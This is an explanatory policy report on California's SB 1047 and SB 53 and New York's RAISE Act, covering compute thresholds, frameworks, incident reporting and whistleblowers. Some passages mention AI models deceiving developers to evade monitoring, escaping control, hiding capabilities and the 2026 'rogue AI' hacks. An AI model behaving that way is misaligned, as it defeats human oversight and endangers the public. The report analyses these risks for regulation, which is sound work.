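The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. One authority can therefore examine a chatbot and the model behind it together. Christoph warned in May 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, that these extra responsibilities would worsen the staff shortage.

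## California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that was vetoed in 2024

Two months after EU negotiators settled their rules for general-purpose models, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that went further in several respects. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the entry on the bill in Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, also written by Wiener. No AI catastrophe happened between the veto and the signing, so comparing the two bills gives a fair idea of what California was willing to require before harm occurred.

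### What the bill required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million.

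The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

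Some duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown.

Later, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited both release and internal use. It therefore clearly covered models that a laboratory used only for its own work, while EU law's coverage of such models is still disputed.

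The company would have made this judgement itself, without needing any agency's approval. But from 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. These incidents included the theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

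The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to cut the customer off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the state's audit rules and any change to the compute threshold. Its members would have included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as representatives of the industry and open-source developers.

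If someone misused a model, its developer's liability would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care. A court would judge this partly by comparing the company's protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The Attorney General could seek a court order against any violation, but could seek fines for a breach of a developer's safety duties only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill did not cap the damages a court could add.

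### Supporters and opponents

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, noted that it created no licensing system and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction, and the professors replied that companies should then not object to being accountable for them. That reply ignores the cost of protocols and audits, which companies would pay even if the dangers never appeared. Two former defence officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber, also endorsed the bill, according to Longterm Wiki.

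Anthropic, the developer of Claude, moved towards support after lawmakers adopted many of its amendments. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Several leading companies already had safety protocols, but nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or test results. Anthropic expected that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time. It still worried that audits might focus on the wrong things and that the Attorney General could sue before any harm occurred.

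OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, because these were a matter of national security and the agencies had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was largely fair, because OpenAI objected mainly to who would regulate and said little about the duties the bill imposed. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also raised concerns, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

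Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, made the most detailed criticism in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that nobody yet had standard tests to show whether a model could cause critical harm, so the bill tied liability to guidance that did not exist. She thought the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what others did with those models, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off.

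Her concern about shutdowns is weaker against the final text, whose shutdown requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control. A shutdown could have affected a start-up renting access from the developer, but not one running an open model on its own machines. Her point about liability is stronger, because a developer's duty of care extended to lightly modified copies of its model, including downloaded copies it no longer controlled.

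Opponents also warned that companies would leave California. Bengio, Hinton and two colleagues replied that moving would achieve little, because the bill covered every developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could still withhold a model from Californians, as Lofgren noted Meta had recently done with some models in Europe, but it would give up customers in what the four professors described as the world's fifth-largest economy.

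### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he objected to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

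Newsom faulted the bill for covering both too little and too much, as Wiener complained afterwards. The two criticisms can both be right if compute is a poor guide to danger. But Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and in 2024 there was little such evidence about catastrophic harm. He asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop workable rules, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

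The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress did publicly oppose the bill. But the center's political arm had campaigned for it, and Newsom did not mention such pressure in his veto message.

### How a cost threshold decays

The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were roughly equivalent in 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that as computing gets cheaper, a developer can pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, in which case the bill would not have covered the model. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold every year, but it had no power over the dollar threshold, which rose with inflation. Because a model had to meet both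 thresholds, lowering the compute threshold would not have covered models that fell below the dollar threshold.

The usual cost figures come from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 5.2 in five years, to about $30 million in 2029. Lindsey gives $31 million and attributes part of the fall to better algorithms, but CNAS counted only hardware. On this trend, the cost would have dropped below $100 million around the middle of 2025. By 2029, $100 million would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's effective threshold in operations would have more than tripled without legislators voting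 to change it.

Prices have not fallen steadily since then. One-year rental contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used for training, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that IntuitionLabs cites. IntuitionLabs found that several providers had raised their list prices again by October 2026. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. That would have cost about $118 million at the October 2025 price and $163 million at the March 2026 price, while the CNAS trend implied about $80 million for 2026. Newer chips may do the same work for less, so the trend may not have ended, but the cost threshold was probably becoming outdated more slowly than critics expected.

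Lindsey cites a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 in early 2025 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The figure comes from an academic who said he got it from the company's press team. It is also a poor guide to the run's cost under the bill, which used market prices rather than a developer's own costs. Market prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs cites median H100 rates of $4.17 an hour at specialist cloud companies and $7.89 at the largest ones, which would put the same run at about $290 million or $550 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that researchers have also not settled which activities to count. A developer near the threshold would have had considerable room to choose a convenient estimate.

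The leading laboratories would have stayed covered despite the decay. CNAS projected that the largest training run would cost $3.6 billion by 2027, because developers increase their computing faster than prices fall. The companies behind them would have escaped, and their number is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

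Better algorithms cause a more serious problem, because they weaken compute thresholds as well as cost thresholds. CNAS projected that a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations for around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. The compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year, according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). An early version of SB 1047 addressed this by covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Lindsey reports that lawmakers had dropped the clause under political pressure by the summer of 2024.

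How much this decay matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models, a law can stop covering older capabilities. CNAS also saw a case for keeping the threshold at 10^26, since it would eventually cover cheap copies of the far stronger models expected in the late 2020s.

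### Model size and dangerous use

Lindsey's article illustrates Newsom's other complaint, that the bill regulated models by size instead of use. He imagines a model smaller than GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, trained only on material useful for building a nuclear or biological weapon. Training GPT-3 took compute equal to about 0.3 percent of the bill's threshold. Nathan Calvin, an adviser on the bill, replied that no regulation can reach tiny specialised models. If so, Lindsey answers, it is fair to question whether regulating large models makes anyone safer. That doubt goes too far, because a law can reduce the danger from general models that millions of people can use even if it cannot stop a determined group from training a small one.

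Rules about how AI is used also have gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, and it proposes preventive rules for the most advanced systems. A ban on use also does little to deter someone who is planning mass murder. SB 1047's first duties would have applied before training, when a developer can estimate a model's training compute but not how people will use it.

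SB 1047 would have used a model's size only to determine which companies had to prepare, test and undergo audits. A company's freedom to release its model would have depended on the risk of critical harm. Newsom was right that a large, harmless model would still have required paperwork, but the bill would not have blocked its release.

### What had to go

Lawmakers had already removed a good deal before the veto. Besides the clause on equivalent performance, they abolished a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have issued detailed guidance, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The bill still failed. These provisions of the final text are missing from SB 53:

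- the ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk;
- the shutdown capability, which developers needed before training;
- yearly independent audits;
- checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing;
- the Board of Frontier Models;
- fines that rose with the cost of training.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and, in altered form, the provisions on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, but it still selected models by size, the approach Newsom had criticised. This suggests that how heavy the duties were mattered more than his stated objection. However, SB 53 also followed the recommendations of Newsom's own expert group and, unlike SB 1047, had Anthropic's outright endorsement.

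The Illinois act later revived compulsory audits, but California has been more cautious. In September 2026 it passed SB 813, which lets the state officially recognise independent organisations that evaluate AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the law does not require any developer to use them.

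## California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (then president of the Carnegie Endowment) and Jennifer Tour Chayes (a dean at the University of California, Berkeley). The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025 and takes no position on any bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on what developers know about their own models but makes sure that outsiders can check their claims. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, includes much of the disclosure that the group recommended but much less of the outside checking.

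### The working group's evidence

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The group responded by counting historical cases, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

They also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. Google had said that a successor to one of its models might, within months, be able to help significantly with high-impact cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from safety documents that the companies published voluntarily and could stop publishing, which was a reason to require disclosure by law.

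The internet is the group's example of a missed opportunity. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and by the 1970s researchers were warning about weak security. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with such incidents one at a time, and the underlying weaknesses remained when the network became commercial and much harder to change.

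The tobacco and oil industries show what can happen when companies keep known dangers to themselves. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the firms paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. The companies' evidence came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

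The group found more encouraging cases in pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars from 1968 despite the car industry's opposition. The rule did not make American cars unaffordable or less competitive.

The tobacco and oil cases support disclosure where a company hides evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share those industries' motives. A frontier developer may also not know what its model can do, so publishing its assessments would reveal little. The group accepts that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, and therefore recommends evaluation by independent experts and legal protection for outside researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid these researchers from testing models for safety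 flaws.

The encouraging cases are evidence for rules stronger than disclosure requirements. A building code limits the height of a stair, and a seat-belt rule specifies what a carmaker must install. SB 53 contains hardly any such rules for the models themselves.

### From the report to the act

Wiener announced on 9 July 2025 that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the Assembly's privacy committee had approved the bill 10 to 0.

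Legislators then cut it back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments:

- removed yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
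- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- dropped models below the compute threshold;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage with yearly advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
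- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- made risk assessments for internal use confidential.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final act requires them to describe how they "approach" a list of topics, which is easier to satisfy with general statements.

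An independent auditor would have examined the evidence, judged whether a company had substantially followed its own protocol, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The audits would not have supplied an outside standard of safety, but without them the state has to find out for itself whether a company is keeping its promises.

The amendments did not satisfy the trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a risky model. The legislature went against this advice to spare smaller companies, but noted in the act that their models might later need further legislation.

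Anthropic supported the bill, telling the committee that it and many other frontier companies already did what the bill required, but that without a law competition could tempt companies to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the bill as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on 29 September.

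### Who and what the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory that a rich company controls falls in the upper tier.

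The count of operations includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

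- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value. SB 1047's damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's.

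The definition has two less obvious limits. First, the harm must come from a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each cause $200 million of damage, totaling $2 billion, would not meet it. Second, the cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. On a plain reading, this excludes an attack in which a criminal uses a model but directs every step, however large the damage. The weapons clause has no such limit, so it covers a model that helps a person who stays in charge throughout.

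### Frameworks and reports

Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
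- its use of outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights (another name for parameters) from theft;
- how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework. This is the act's most important step beyond the voluntary policies of earlier years, which a company could ignore without legal consequences. But the act does not set thresholds or specify how strong safeguards should be. A developer could accept a level of risk that most experts would call reckless and still comply, as long as it disclosed this and followed its policy.

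A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must review the document every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. The public may therefore not learn that a company has weakened a safeguard until weeks later. Critics can challenge the justification, but the act does not empower any agency to reject it.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer must give only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report may appear on the day of release, so people outside the company may have no chance to object beforehand.

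When a large developer assesses catastrophic risk from models it keeps for its own use, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Transparency reports do not cover these models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this reporting duty particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release.

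The table separates what the act itself requires from what it leaves to the company.

| Duty | What the act fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Ten topics, publication, yearly review, compliance | Risk thresholds, safeguards, role of outside assessors |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | Contents, and publication by the day of release | How thoroughly to test, and whether to release |
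| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Delivery to the Office of Emergency Services | What to assess, and any reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule |
| Incident reports (all frontier developers) | Four kinds of incident, with deadlines | Whether an event fits a definition, at least at first |
| Truthfulness (all frontier developers) | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Nothing |

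The act thus sets firm rules about what companies disclose but leaves the level of safety almost entirely to them. None of its operative sections makes a company liable for being careless. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, but SB 53 says only, in its introductory findings, that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Brookings, a US think tank, therefore overstated the act's effect when it wrote that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

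### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
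- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably and materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its report later, which partly addresses the trade groups' complaint that 15 days may be too short for a full investigation.

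The definitions of a reportable incident are narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first definition. Only deception by a model is reportable before anyone suffers harm. That definition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, since developers run such evaluations to study it.

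The act defines the same term more broadly in its whistleblower chapter, where unauthorised access to a model's weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. The wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what a company must report.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

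### Whistleblowers

Frontier developers may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell its directors about the reports each quarter.

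An employee who sues to enforce these rights has to show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal costs.

The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is that a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role would not qualify, even though they could notice a danger before the safety team does. Neither would a contractor hired to attack the company's model in tests. The working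 group had asked whether the protections should cover contractors, and observed that wider coverage would strengthen accountability but cost companies more.

The engineer does have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. If a company ignored its published framework, the engineer could report it safely, because that is a violation. The general law does not cover dangers that break no rule, such as a serious risk that the framework never mentions. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this gap, and SB 53 closes it only for safety staff.

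### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule is aimed at companies that publicly deny what their own research has found, as in the tobacco case.

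Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. For the larger developer, the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a company that gained a few weeks on its competitors might earn far more than it would pay.

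SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, publish basic facts and tell the truth, but it provides civil penalties only for large developers.

### The first year

Many companies had little to change when the act took effect in January 2026. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, its transparency duties formalise what a few developers such as Anthropic were already doing. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had also told legislators that Google DeepMind and Microsoft took similar approaches. Under the act, a company could now break the law by failing to follow such a document.

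A dispute over this began within six weeks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards in case a model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

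OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model, which described narrower circumstances in which the extra safeguards were necessary.

The complaint supports the case for disclosure, because an outside group could compare OpenAI's promise with its account of a release and accuse it of a specific violation without access to internal documents. But OpenAI had written the rule itself, and it published its own interpretation of the rule with the model. Penalties for breaking clear promises also give companies a reason to make vague ones. A court might reject OpenAI's interpretation, but only the Attorney General can bring such a case.

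The laboratory incidents of summer 2026 raised doubts about the act's definitions. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's incident, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By mid-September, Newsom had signed AI bills including legislation on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

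In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the act into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the group, co-wrote the guide. Another author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic. The guide is therefore better evidence of what the designers intended than of how well the approach has worked.

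One argument for SB 53 is that it helps with the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because companies' disclosures can provide the facts needed to write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

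According to the Carnegie guide, how much California learns will depend partly on which companies the law covers, how detailed the frameworks have to be, and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. The guide also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

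This defence of SB 53 is reasonable, but it depends on what the disclosures contain. The narrow incident definitions keep many near misses out of the official record, although regulators could learn from those events with the least harm. Assessments of internal use go to the state but not the public, and without audits nobody has to check their accuracy. ARI, an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act makes no provision for an emergency. If a disclosure revealed that a catastrophe was close, SB 53 would not give California the power to stop the model.

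The first official evidence is due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General begin their yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It can propose a measure other than training compute, but only the legislature can adopt one.

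## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that followed it

On 12 June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Its sponsors were two Democrats, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. In a statement that day, Gounardes (2025) compared its safeguards to the seat belts and airbags that parents expect in a car. The comparison suited the bill, which banned the release of models that remained too dangerous, but it suits the final law much less well because Governor Hochul insisted on replacing most of the text with California's. Illinois copied the same text in 2026 and added the yearly audits that California's legislators had removed.

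### What New York first passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June, placed its main duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. As in SB 1047, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The bill also counted some models made by distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one to have similar abilities.

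Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond development and evaluation, the developer had to adopt a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. The bill prohibited the model's release or use if it would still create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention.

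The developer would have judged the risk itself, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court. The bill also addressed the worry that developers would be liable for anything other people did with their models. Harm inflicted by someone else counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

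The text passed in June has no provisions for yearly audits or whistleblower protection, although Cooley lists both among those that the later rewrite removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) indicates that they belonged to earlier drafts.

### The governor's rewrite

The bill reached Hochul only in December. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators agree to amend it soon afterwards, a bargain known as a chapter amendment. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with SB 53, with minimal changes. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused.

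Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote Hochul's complaint when she signed the bill that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She wanted companies to publish frameworks with standardised criteria. Her complaint had some basis, since each company would have had to decide for itself which risks were unreasonable and which safeguards were appropriate. But the replacement text, like SB 53, is more specific only about the documents it requires.

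Hochul was also under pressure from industry. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Lapowsky found that one industry group had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. That December, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the fund had scared the governor.

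There is little evidence that money changed her mind. Her spokesperson denied that donations had any effect, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources also said that her proposal went beyond what the state's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, so that group's demands cannot explain all of it.

The sponsors won back several points before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the most important as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports instead of 15 days, a new oversight office, and stricter requirements for what a framework must contain. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state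 a better argument against a framework written in generalities.

The table compares the June bill with the final text (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul signed that text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
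| Distilled models | Covered if their computing cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Releasing an unreasonably risky model | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Reportable incidents | Included theft of a model and failed controls, if they showed increased risk | California's narrower definition |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
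| Ownership disclosure and fees | None | Both, for large frontier developers |
| Agency receiving reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

### What the changes do

The largest change is the removal of the release ban. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The June bill would have required the developer to reduce the risk to a reasonable level or withhold the model. The final law allows the developer to release the model if its own framework permits, but requires it to publish a summary of the test result by the day of release.

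The switch from spending to revenue changes which companies must write such a framework. The June bill would have treated a start-up as a large developer if it spent $150 million on a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even if it earned only $80 million a year. Under the final law, that start-up must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it does not have to write a framework or describe its risk assessments. The final law also covers some models that the June bill would have missed, such as one trained with the same amount of computing for $90 million by a company with $2 billion in revenue. New York thus avoided the cost threshold that would have weakened SB 1047 as computing became cheaper, but its framework requirement leaves out developers that have raised a lot of investment and sold little.

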